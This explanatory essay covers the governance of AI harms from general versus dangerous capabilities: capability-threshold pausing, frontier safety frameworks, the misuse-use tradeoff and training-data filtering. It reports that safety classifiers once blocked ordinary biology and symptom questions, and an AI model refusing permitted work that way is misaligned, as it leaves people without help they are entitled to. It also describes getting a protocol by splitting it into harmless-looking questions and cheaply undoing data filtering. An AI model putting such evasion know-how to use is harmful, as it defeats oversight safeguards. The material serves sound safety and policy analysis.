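# Governing AI harms that arise from general capabilities rather than specific dangerous ones

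## General capabilities and dangerous capabilities

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, translating, holding a conversation, making images and writing software. People can use almost any of these abilities to do harm, and sometimes the abilities cause harm that nobody intended. The best-known safety rules for the most advanced models have developers test a model for a short list of specialised abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and add protections or hold the model back if it has them. These tests don't cover most harms from ordinary abilities, and governing those harms is a different problem.

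A charity might ask a chatbot for a persuasive fundraising email, and a fraudster might ask for one that persuades pensioners to give to a charity that does not exist. Both requests call on the same skill, and the two emails may hardly differ. By contrast, few people ever need a laboratory protocol for viral recovery, which Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* explains as recreating a virus from scratch. Blocking requests for such protocols would inconvenience some virologists, but a developer could not remove persuasive writing without losing most of what makes a chatbot useful.

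A general capability is an ability that most uses of a model draw on, such as persuasive writing. A dangerous capability is a specific ability that removes an obstacle on an identifiable path to severe harm. The standard example is helping a novice recover a known pathogen. Viral recovery also has legitimate uses in research, which makes it a dual-use capability, meaning a specialised ability with both valuable and severely harmful applications. Some writers use "dual-use" more broadly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, applies "inherently dual-use" to the same broad abilities that could automate office work. In that sense, writing a fundraising email is dual-use, and so is nearly everything else a model does, so the narrower sense is more useful.

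### Ladders and gates

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill is dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno considers the danger significant when the change lets more people cause the harm, or makes the attempt much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide.

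Musheno pictures this as ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be. The ladder is whatever the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, materials, staff or a distribution network. A state laboratory starts with most of its ladder built, while a lone amateur starts with very little. AI adds some rungs, such as information, code, translation and help when a step fails, but leaves others missing. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment or write any amount of propaganda, but it does not supply the centrifuges or an audience that trusts the propagandist.

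Viral recovery shows how much the missing rungs can matter. UK AISI found that non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Doing the work at a laboratory bench is another matter. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), or *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026)

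In one trial, 153 novices attempted the core steps. Four of the 77 who had AI completed them, against five of the 76 who had only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect in either direction, and stronger models have appeared since. AI did seem to help with one step, growing cells. Among participants who stayed to the end, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded at it, against 40 of 64 without.

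Translation is a hard case for the CSIS definition. Musheno counts it among the steps toward harm that AI can add. A fraud ring might have phone numbers, bank accounts and a tested script, but no one who writes Danish. A model that translates removes the last obstacle between the ring and its Danish victims. Translation is dangerous when that ring uses it, but plainly not when a tourist does. The definition therefore applies to a combination of ability, actor and path, and some such combination exists for almost any general ability. Translation stays out of the dangerous class because it is not a specific ability and because the harm from this kind of fraud, though real, is not severe in the way an epidemic is.

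Coding is a harder case because ordinary programming is a general capability, but it can grow into a dangerous one, breaking into computer systems. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train that model to attack software. The skill emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. General and dangerous capabilities evidently differ by degree here, but a tester can still isolate the writing of attacks and count the successes, which is hardly possible for "writing well".

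Voice cloning is as specific as any ability on a list of dangerous capabilities, but its typical harm is a long series of separate frauds, which looks much more like the harm that general capabilities do. Most people who use AI never need to imitate a particular person's voice, and the path to harm is obvious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to impostors posing as a loved one. In one study the report cites, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

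### Marginal risk and diffuse harm

A model may help a wrongdoer and still add little to what they could already do. The risk it does add is called marginal risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. The idea has been prominent in debates about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such a model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats abilities that are already cheap and available elsewhere. The framework also notes that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically. If a fraud ring uses a model to translate its messages, the baseline would be the free translation tools that existed before chatbots, and the model would add only the improvement from stilted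 messages to fluent ones.

Much then depends on the baseline, and developers do not agree on one. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk climbs while every comparison looks reassuring. As a hypothetical example, if each new model raised fraud losses by 2% over the model before it, every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after ten releases the losses would be about 22% higher.

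*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms rather than as percentages, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Fraud is common, so a model that makes it slightly easier could do more total damage than one that makes a rarely attempted crime much easier.

Diffuse harms are many small or slow injuries spread over many people, with no single large event. Frauds with cloned voices are small only compared with a catastrophe, and each has a victim and a date, whereas slow injuries may have neither. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them answers. These students did better in practice, but after losing access to the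 tutor they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never had it. Giving answers is a very general capability, and no single answer from the tutor was harmful.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, study harm that builds up through repetition and feedback. In their example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading and contains nothing prohibited, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would pass them all. Over many sessions, however, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and supplies more of them, until the person finds it hard to consider alternatives.

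Li and colleagues present this as a scenario, not a finding, and they cite studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness in the short run. Repeated use alone is not evidence of harm. But they give good reasons why real harm of this kind would be hard to establish. Unlike a dangerous answer, a gradual loss of independent judgment leaves no record that someone can copy and inspect. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a person who grows isolated while using an assistant may have turned to it because of the isolation. And an average across all users can hide a group that is doing badly.

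The same pattern can hold for a whole society. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes an earlier work, *Beyond the Individual*, which attributes societal harm to "the widespread, repetitive or accumulative character of the practice" and predicts that it will appear later than harm to individuals.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to do harm. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The categories overlap and do not cover everything. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. An AI-assisted biological attack could therefore be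 a systemic risk under the Act and misuse under Bengio and colleagues' categories.

Fluent writing can produce harm in all of these ways. The fraudster's email is an example of misuse, and it works partly because readers can no longer tell AI text from human text. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who had chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o model for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. How much fraud has resulted is uncertain. Victims and institutions are often too embarrassed to report it, and most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, which cannot show how common the crime is.

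A chatbot's bad advice is a malfunction. For example, someone might ask for the safe dose of a common medicine and get a wrong figure, stated as confidently as a right one. The request is innocent and involves no rare knowledge. Current techniques make such failures less frequent, but Bengio and colleagues judge that the failure rate is still too high for many high-stakes settings.

Letters of complaint show how a systemic harm might arise. One study in the same report estimated that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written without it. Each customer who uses a model for this acts reasonably, and each letter is acceptable. But if most customers do it, the company receives a flood of equally polished letters, and its staff can no longer use careful writing to identify the serious grievances. The study measured only the advantage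 to the individual, so this wider effect is conjecture, and fears of a flood can be exaggerated. On social media, only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading had been classified as AI-generated.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, describes dangerous capabilities as able to cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems (ones that pursue goals their makers did not intend) or simple failure. The distinction between general and dangerous capabilities therefore does not depend on whether anyone intends harm.

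### The origin of dangerous-capability tests

By 2023, researchers were already testing models for bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the copying of protected text. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued for also testing for much larger harms. The group included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as academics and independent researchers. They proposed dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations to test whether it was inclined to. Sufficiently worrying results would be grounds to delay or pause training, or not to release the model.

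The paper uses "extreme" to cover damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and comparable disruption of the social and political order. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation. Persuasion and manipulation, which is also on the list, remains a disputed entry. The paper counts a significant erosion of public discourse as a possible extreme harm, so its idea of catastrophe extends beyond weapons.

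Shevlane and colleagues deliberately excluded "generically useful capabilities", such as understanding text and browsing the internet, from their proposal, though they granted that these might contribute to extreme risks. They also excluded structural risks, which depend so heavily on social, political and economic forces that testing the model reveals less about them. Finally, they left out harm from models performing important tasks incompetently, because existing tests of accuracy and robustness were better suited to measuring it.

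These choices were sensible for a method meant to prevent catastrophes, where waiting for the first incident could be ruinous. But they exclude every example given above of harm from fluent writing. One scam email is too small to count as extreme, the wrong dose counts as incompetence, and the flood of letters counts as structural. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause all three harms, so passing doesn't show that it is safe in daily use. Li and colleagues warn against a similar mistake, treating a clean sample of outputs as proof that sustained use is safe.

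The World Internet Conference report recommends dangerous-capability evaluation before release only where harm would be urgent, widespread and hard to reverse. It recommends rapid response for frequent harms with local effects, which include most fraud, long-term monitoring for harms that build up slowly across a population, and routine management for minor, correctable ones. The scheme relies on qualitative judgment, with no numerical cut-offs, and doesn't specify who should do this work or what powers they should have.

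## How a rule that pauses development at a capability threshold works

Shevlane and colleagues wanted worrying test results to be grounds for stopping work on a model. To turn this into a rule, someone has to decide beforehand which results are bad enough to stop work and what would let it resume.

The rule begins with a threat model, an account of who could cause severe harm with a model's help, and how. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that harm becomes possible, and evaluates whether a model has reached it. If it has, development pauses. The developer then repairs the model or strengthens the protections around it, and work resumes once new evidence shows that the danger has fallen far enough. A general moratorium would instead stop all advanced development for a time, regardless of test results.

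### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, gave the fullest statement of the rule in 2023. They wanted every leading developer to stop when any one of them found a sufficiently dangerous capability, since a single company that carried on might be enough to cause severe harm. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
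2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer, perhaps with an auditor, finds out why the model failed and adds safety measures.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches certain safety thresholds.

The pause would cover more than the model that failed. Its developer would stop training that model and similar ones, postpone any further training runs, and hold back their release. It would also restrict customers' access to similar models already on the market. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so Alaga and Schuett want participants to stop releasing their most advanced models in that form. Developers would also stop publishing related research, because it could help others build the same ability.

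Meanwhile, the developer would isolate the model, for example on computers with no network connection, and guard it more closely against theft. It might then retrain the model, release it in stages, limit who can use it, or restrict its internet access. Alaga and Schuett admit that existing techniques may not be good enough.

The proposal does not specify where the threshold should lie. If it is too low, it would halt expensive work for little reason, and if it is too high, it would let dangerous models through. The proposal also leaves open how alike two models must be to count as similar, so a company might have to withdraw its product because of tests on a rival's model. It suggests a stricter standard for resuming development than for pausing it, so a model that failed one set of tests would have to pass a harder and more varied set.

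Alaga and Schuett write that pausing development is so intrusive that it may be appropriate only if remedies afterward would be insufficient. An epidemic clearly meets this condition, because no compensation could undo it. After a fraud, a bank can sometimes return the money and a court can punish the thief, so the argument for halting a model's development to prevent fraud is much weaker.

### Four ways to make developers pause

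In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% at least somewhat agreed that leading AI companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is much less clear what would make a company pause when that could cost it billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett compare four arrangements for pausing.

| Version | Why developers would pause | Who checks that they do | Who decides when work resumes |
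|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally, though employees may blow the whistle | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract | The other developers, who can claim penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | The law | A regulator, which can impose fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

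Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to arrange, but Alaga and Schuett like it least. Developers that run their own tests can, intentionally or not, run them in a way that keeps their models' scores below the threshold. An agreement to pause would bind its members, but a company could still continue development and accept the penalty. Competitors that agree to pause together may also break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett think separate agreements with a third party might avoid this problem, and they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, make pausing a condition of membership.

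They find the mutual auditor particularly promising. The same organisation would run the same tests on every company's models, and it would have less reason than the developers to want them to pass. But the companies would have to trust it with decisions that could ruin them. If each company chose its own auditor instead, a company that was falling behind might welcome a failed test, because the pause would let it catch up. Testing also carries some danger, because the tester has to draw out the dangerous behaviour it is checking for.

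A legal duty to pause would remove the need for every company to agree. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, moved towards supporting such a duty in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, but argues that the field must slow down. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing power for AI research but prefers to block training and release until matching safeguards exist, because this block would reward companies for making their technology safer. New legislation could let a federal standards centre decide when to order such a pause.

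### The rule in company frameworks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards. All three frameworks require less at the threshold than Alaga and Schuett propose, and none can force a rival company to stop development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI chose these areas using five criteria and set two thresholds for each. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open a new route with no ready precedent. Only the Critical threshold can pause development. OpenAI can keep developing a High model if it secures the model against theft, but may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently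 minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI had not defined these safeguards when it published this version in April 2025, and it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had.

OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally capable model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. Under coordinated pausing, by contrast, a rival's dangerous model is a reason for everyone to stop.

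Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) uses thresholds called critical capability levels. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm and the minimum set of abilities a model would need to make that harm possible. It sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, so that a model does not pass the critical level between full assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually centres on safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead. Version 3.1 also added lower levels in some areas for harm that is significant but not severe.

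A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, made in a form others can assess. For misuse, Google requires the safeguards behind this argument only before external release. Internal use and further development can continue as long as Google considers the model's security adequate, so the threshold mostly restricts release. Google can also consider whether similar models with few protections are already public, which would lower the marginal risk of releasing its own.

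Anthropic once came closest to the full rule. In 2023 it promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It replaced that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Alaga and Schuett proposed that all developers pause together because of this same problem. Anthropic instead separated the measures it will carry out alone from those it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" by itself.

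When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic's main obligations are now to maintain protections and explain its decisions. For instance, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones. These include security against theft and classifiers, automated filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a report on whether it believes it has crossed any thresholds and whether its models' benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision, but if their reasoning depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

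Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but Anthropic cannot yet match their protections. Otherwise, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

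### Anthropic's November delay

The threshold for automated research soon became a practical concern. Anthropic considers it crossed if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. If more computing power and better methods made training 9 times more powerful in a normal year, they would make it 81 times more powerful in a year at double the pace.

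On 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

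These judgements concern different models, so they do not contradict one another. But they would make poor triggers for an automatic pause, because nobody could say with confidence which model crossed the threshold or when. Anthropic acknowledged in its July policy that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protection against theft, while CyberScoop describes a six-week delay to a model's release. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no safety incident had prompted it. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and its competitors did not have to stop.

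CyberScoop also quotes Amodei on a pause that follows the rule more closely. Anthropic had recently held back the general release of new models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough for such capable systems. It could release the models once it had improved the classifiers.

Amodei has also proposed a different kind of pause, in which a developer must wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A fixed wait gives testers time to look for problems, but it ends on schedule even if the problems they find haven't been fixed.

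### What counts as severe

These rules differ in how severe a harm must be before they apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations and published in 2026, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI may not release the model.

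The same event can therefore be severe under one of OpenAI's frameworks and not the other. A cyberattack that cost $2 billion would exceed the legal framework's figure but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's. A wave of small frauds might cost just as much without counting towards either figure in the legal framework, because each fraud is a separate incident.

Google sets no numerical threshold for severe harm. Anthropic describes catastrophic risks as those with the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and deliberately avoids a statutory definition. The lack of precise definitions leaves room for judgement about unfamiliar dangers, but makes it harder for an outsider to show that a company has broken its own policy.

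Lawmakers must also decide which models need scrutiny, and they have used the amount of computation used in training as a shortcut. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶, ten times as many. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, without testing the model's abilities. The EU law requires developers of models above its threshold to assess and reduce risks, while California's requires the largest developers of the models it covers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law requires a pause when a model crosses its threshold.

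The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to its danger, because a small model trained to imitate a large one may be more capable than expected from its own training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the legal computing thresholds, and it covers such small models if their abilities jump unexpectedly.

### From a failed test to a release

Suppose OpenAI has a new model nearly ready for release and is following its Preparedness Framework. The model counts as High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021.

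OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages: forming the idea, acquiring materials, growing the agent, preparing it, and releasing it. Some questions are about what to do when a laboratory step goes wrong. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker might get around refusals. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached the threshold, and in this example the model exceeds them.

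An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can accept that the model is High or ask for stronger evidence, such as a trial in a real laboratory. AI has helped novices more clearly with written protocols than with laboratory work, so a committee that relied on written tests would trigger the rule sooner than one that required a laboratory trial. OpenAI reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

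If the committee rates the model High, the release has to wait. Staff secure the model against theft, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and set up monitoring to catch any it answers anyway. They might also give vetted virologists separate access. They choose a measure of success and a minimum result for each safeguard. Testers might then discover that they can get a full protocol by splitting it into harmless-looking questions. Staff could respond by extending the monitoring to whole conversations and testing again.

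When the safeguards pass, staff report the evidence to the committee, which can recommend release, request more tests or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. The released model contains as much virology knowledge as the one that failed the test. The safeguards work because dangerous requests are specialised enough to recognise.

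If the tests showed that the model was Critical, OpenAI would have to stop developing it, not just delay its release. A Critical model is one that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without human intervention. Under coordinated pausing, the first failed test would already have stopped training, and other companies would have paused work on similar models.

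### What the rule needs

A pause of this kind depends on four conditions:

- Someone must be able to describe the path from the model's ability to the harm. Google derives its critical levels from such paths, and without one a tester would not know which abilities to measure.
- A test must track how far the model has opened that path, which is difficult even in biology.
- The risk must jump at some level of ability, as it might when a novice can suddenly do what used to take an expert. If it rose evenly, one stopping point would be as arbitrary as another.
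- The developer must have a repair that would make it safe to resume. Alaga and Schuett warn that some dangers might require an entirely new approach to building AI, and a pause for one of those could last indefinitely.

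## How these harms differ from dual-use risks

If a developer pauses work because its model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, it can remove virology papers from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give full access only to vetted laboratories. None of these measures works well when the harm comes from a general ability, such as writing convincing letters.

The table below compares biology, cybersecurity (the intermediate case) and fluent generation, which here means producing text, images or speech that could pass for human work.

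| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Fluent generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer separate the harmful skill from the useful one? | Partly, since much of it is specialist knowledge | Hardly, since attackers and defenders look for the same flaws | No |
| Does the harm show in the output? | Often | Attack code is recognisable, but permission to use it is not | Rarely |
| How many people want the skill for good reasons? | Few need the dangerous part | Many programmers, fewer security testers | Nearly everyone |
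| What still stands in the attacker's way? | Materials, laboratory skill, a means of spreading the agent | The target's own defences | Spam filters, bank checks, the victim's doubts |
| How bad is the worst single event? | An epidemic | The failure of critical infrastructure | Usually one person's or one company's loss |

### Harm that depends on context

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that such an email is otherwise ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the person requesting the email doesn't need to show it to the model. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

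Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, safety depends on who is using a model, for what purpose and in what setting, and is not a property of the model itself. The model usually lacks this information. For instance, it cannot tell whether an essay question is homework. Even a model that refused to write anything false could help a disinformation campaign, whose operators could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media contributed about 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false content did.

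Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that models should refuse to make them. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The dispute is therefore largely about how many exceptions there are, and the most important possible exception is biology.

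In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor treated biology much like phishing. They argued that information about pathogens was already online and that most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary synthetic biology, so a model could be certain never to help only by refusing all bioengineering requests. Part of this argument is now weaker, because Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic's tests found Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift" that they could not get anywhere else. The phishing argument remains stronger, because an attacker can hide an attachment from a very capable model as easily as from a weak one.

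In cybersecurity, an AI model's output often reveals the subject but not the user's purpose. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks for the most effective ways to hack a particular network. That person could be a criminal or a professional looking for weaknesses to repair.

### Demand, barriers and the worst event

Biology has many more legitimate users than virology, as Anthropic found when it released Fable 5. Its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Opus 5, an older and less capable model. The block also affected people asking about a symptom or lab result, and some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic said that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifiers' rules in detail, which cut the number of blocked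 questions by about 85%, according to Constantin, while still blocking questions about virology and toxicology.

Research on pathogens and toxins has legitimate uses too. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. But the dangerous part of biology is small enough that a developer can block it and leave most of the field open, whereas email has no separate dangerous part to block.

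Dual-use risks also differ in the barriers that remain after a model has answered. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules and made it reward them instead. After a few hours on a 2015 laptop, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. But an attacker would still have to make one. Export controls already restrict many of the ingredients, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest that companies selling chemical synthesis should screen their orders.

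Attack code needs no laboratory and can run immediately, so the main barrier in cybersecurity is the target's own defences. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but this only helps if they do so before attackers exploit them.

Sometimes the effort of writing is the only barrier to misuse, and an AI that writes fluently removes it. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them where the text came from. Other barriers remain. An email scanner can block a harmful link no matter who wrote the message, and a propagandist with unlimited text still needs social media accounts that look authentic. Anderljung and Hazell note that platforms could make such accounts harder to get by checking identity documents or charging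 a small fee.

The more harm a single failure could cause, the more reliable a safeguard has to be. A filter that misses one in a hundred dangerous requests about pathogens may be inadequate, because one success could start an epidemic. The same miss rate would be excellent for a scam filter, because each scam that got through would harm one victim or one company.

### The misuse-use tradeoff

Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff and assess it by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is how much a restriction reduces misuse divided by how much it reduces legitimate use. A larger product means a stronger case for the restriction.

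A simplified version of the test fits in one line. Restricting a type of request is worthwhile when

**p·h·d > (1 − p)·b**

Here p is the share of requests that are malicious, h is the average harm from a malicious use, d is the fraction of that harm the restriction prevents, and b is the average benefit lost per legitimate use. The left side is the harm prevented per request, and the right side is the benefit lost per request. The figures in these two examples are invented.

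| | Help with a pathogen | Persuasive email |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share (p) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Harm per malicious use (h) | $10 million | $1,000 |
| Fraction of harm prevented (d) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Benefit lost per legitimate use (b) | $100 | $1 |
| Harm prevented per request | $50,000 | half a cent |
| Benefit lost per request | $99 | about $1 |
| Worthwhile? | Yes | No |

The pathogen restriction prevents about 500 times as much harm as it causes, while the email restriction causes about 200 times as much as it prevents. The guesses would have to be badly wrong to reverse either result. With the other figures unchanged, the pathogen restriction would be worthwhile even if only one request in 50,000 were malicious, while the email restriction would be worthwhile only if at least about one in 50 were.

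The email restriction prevents little because a fraudster can write the message by hand, use another model or describe it as marketing. But even a restriction that stopped all the harm would fail the test, because it would prevent 10 cents of harm per email at a cost of about a dollar.

A restriction can fail the test even when the harm is large. If people wrote a billion such emails, 100,000 would be malicious and would do $100 million of damage. The restriction would prevent $5 million of that damage but lose about $1 billion in benefits. That much fraud is good reason to act, but with a better-aimed measure. A filter that prevented the same 5% of the harm but blocked only one legitimate email in 1,000 would pass the test, because the benefit lost per legitimate email would fall to a tenth of a cent.

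A single email seldom contains enough information for such a precise filter, so Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking for users who repeatedly produce suspicious text. More generally, they expect measures taken closer to the harm to be better targeted, because whoever takes them can see what a user produced and did with it. They favour restricting the capability itself when later measures would be too weak, the harm is large, or the restriction hardly affects honest users.

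The inequality is hard to apply reliably because nobody has reliable figures for most of its inputs. An average also hides how much the harm varies between cases. Most attempts to misuse help with a pathogen would probably fail, but a very rare one might kill thousands, so an estimate of h depends almost entirely on an event that may never have happened.

### Taking knowledge out of a model

If a developer could delete the harmful ability and leave everything else intact, honest users would lose almost nothing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried this with biology by training language models from scratch on filtered data. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents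 and restore the harmless ones.

The resulting models did poorly on questions about dual-use biology, which stood in for real weapons knowledge, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The gap in their knowledge was also fairly durable. An attacker with a model's parameters can train it further on the missing subject, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this, over ten times as many as models with protections added after training.

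*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing this filter would take less than $100 of computing, though the attacker would also need suitable documents, which could cost far more. In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict protein sequences and left viral proteins out of the training data. The models became worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

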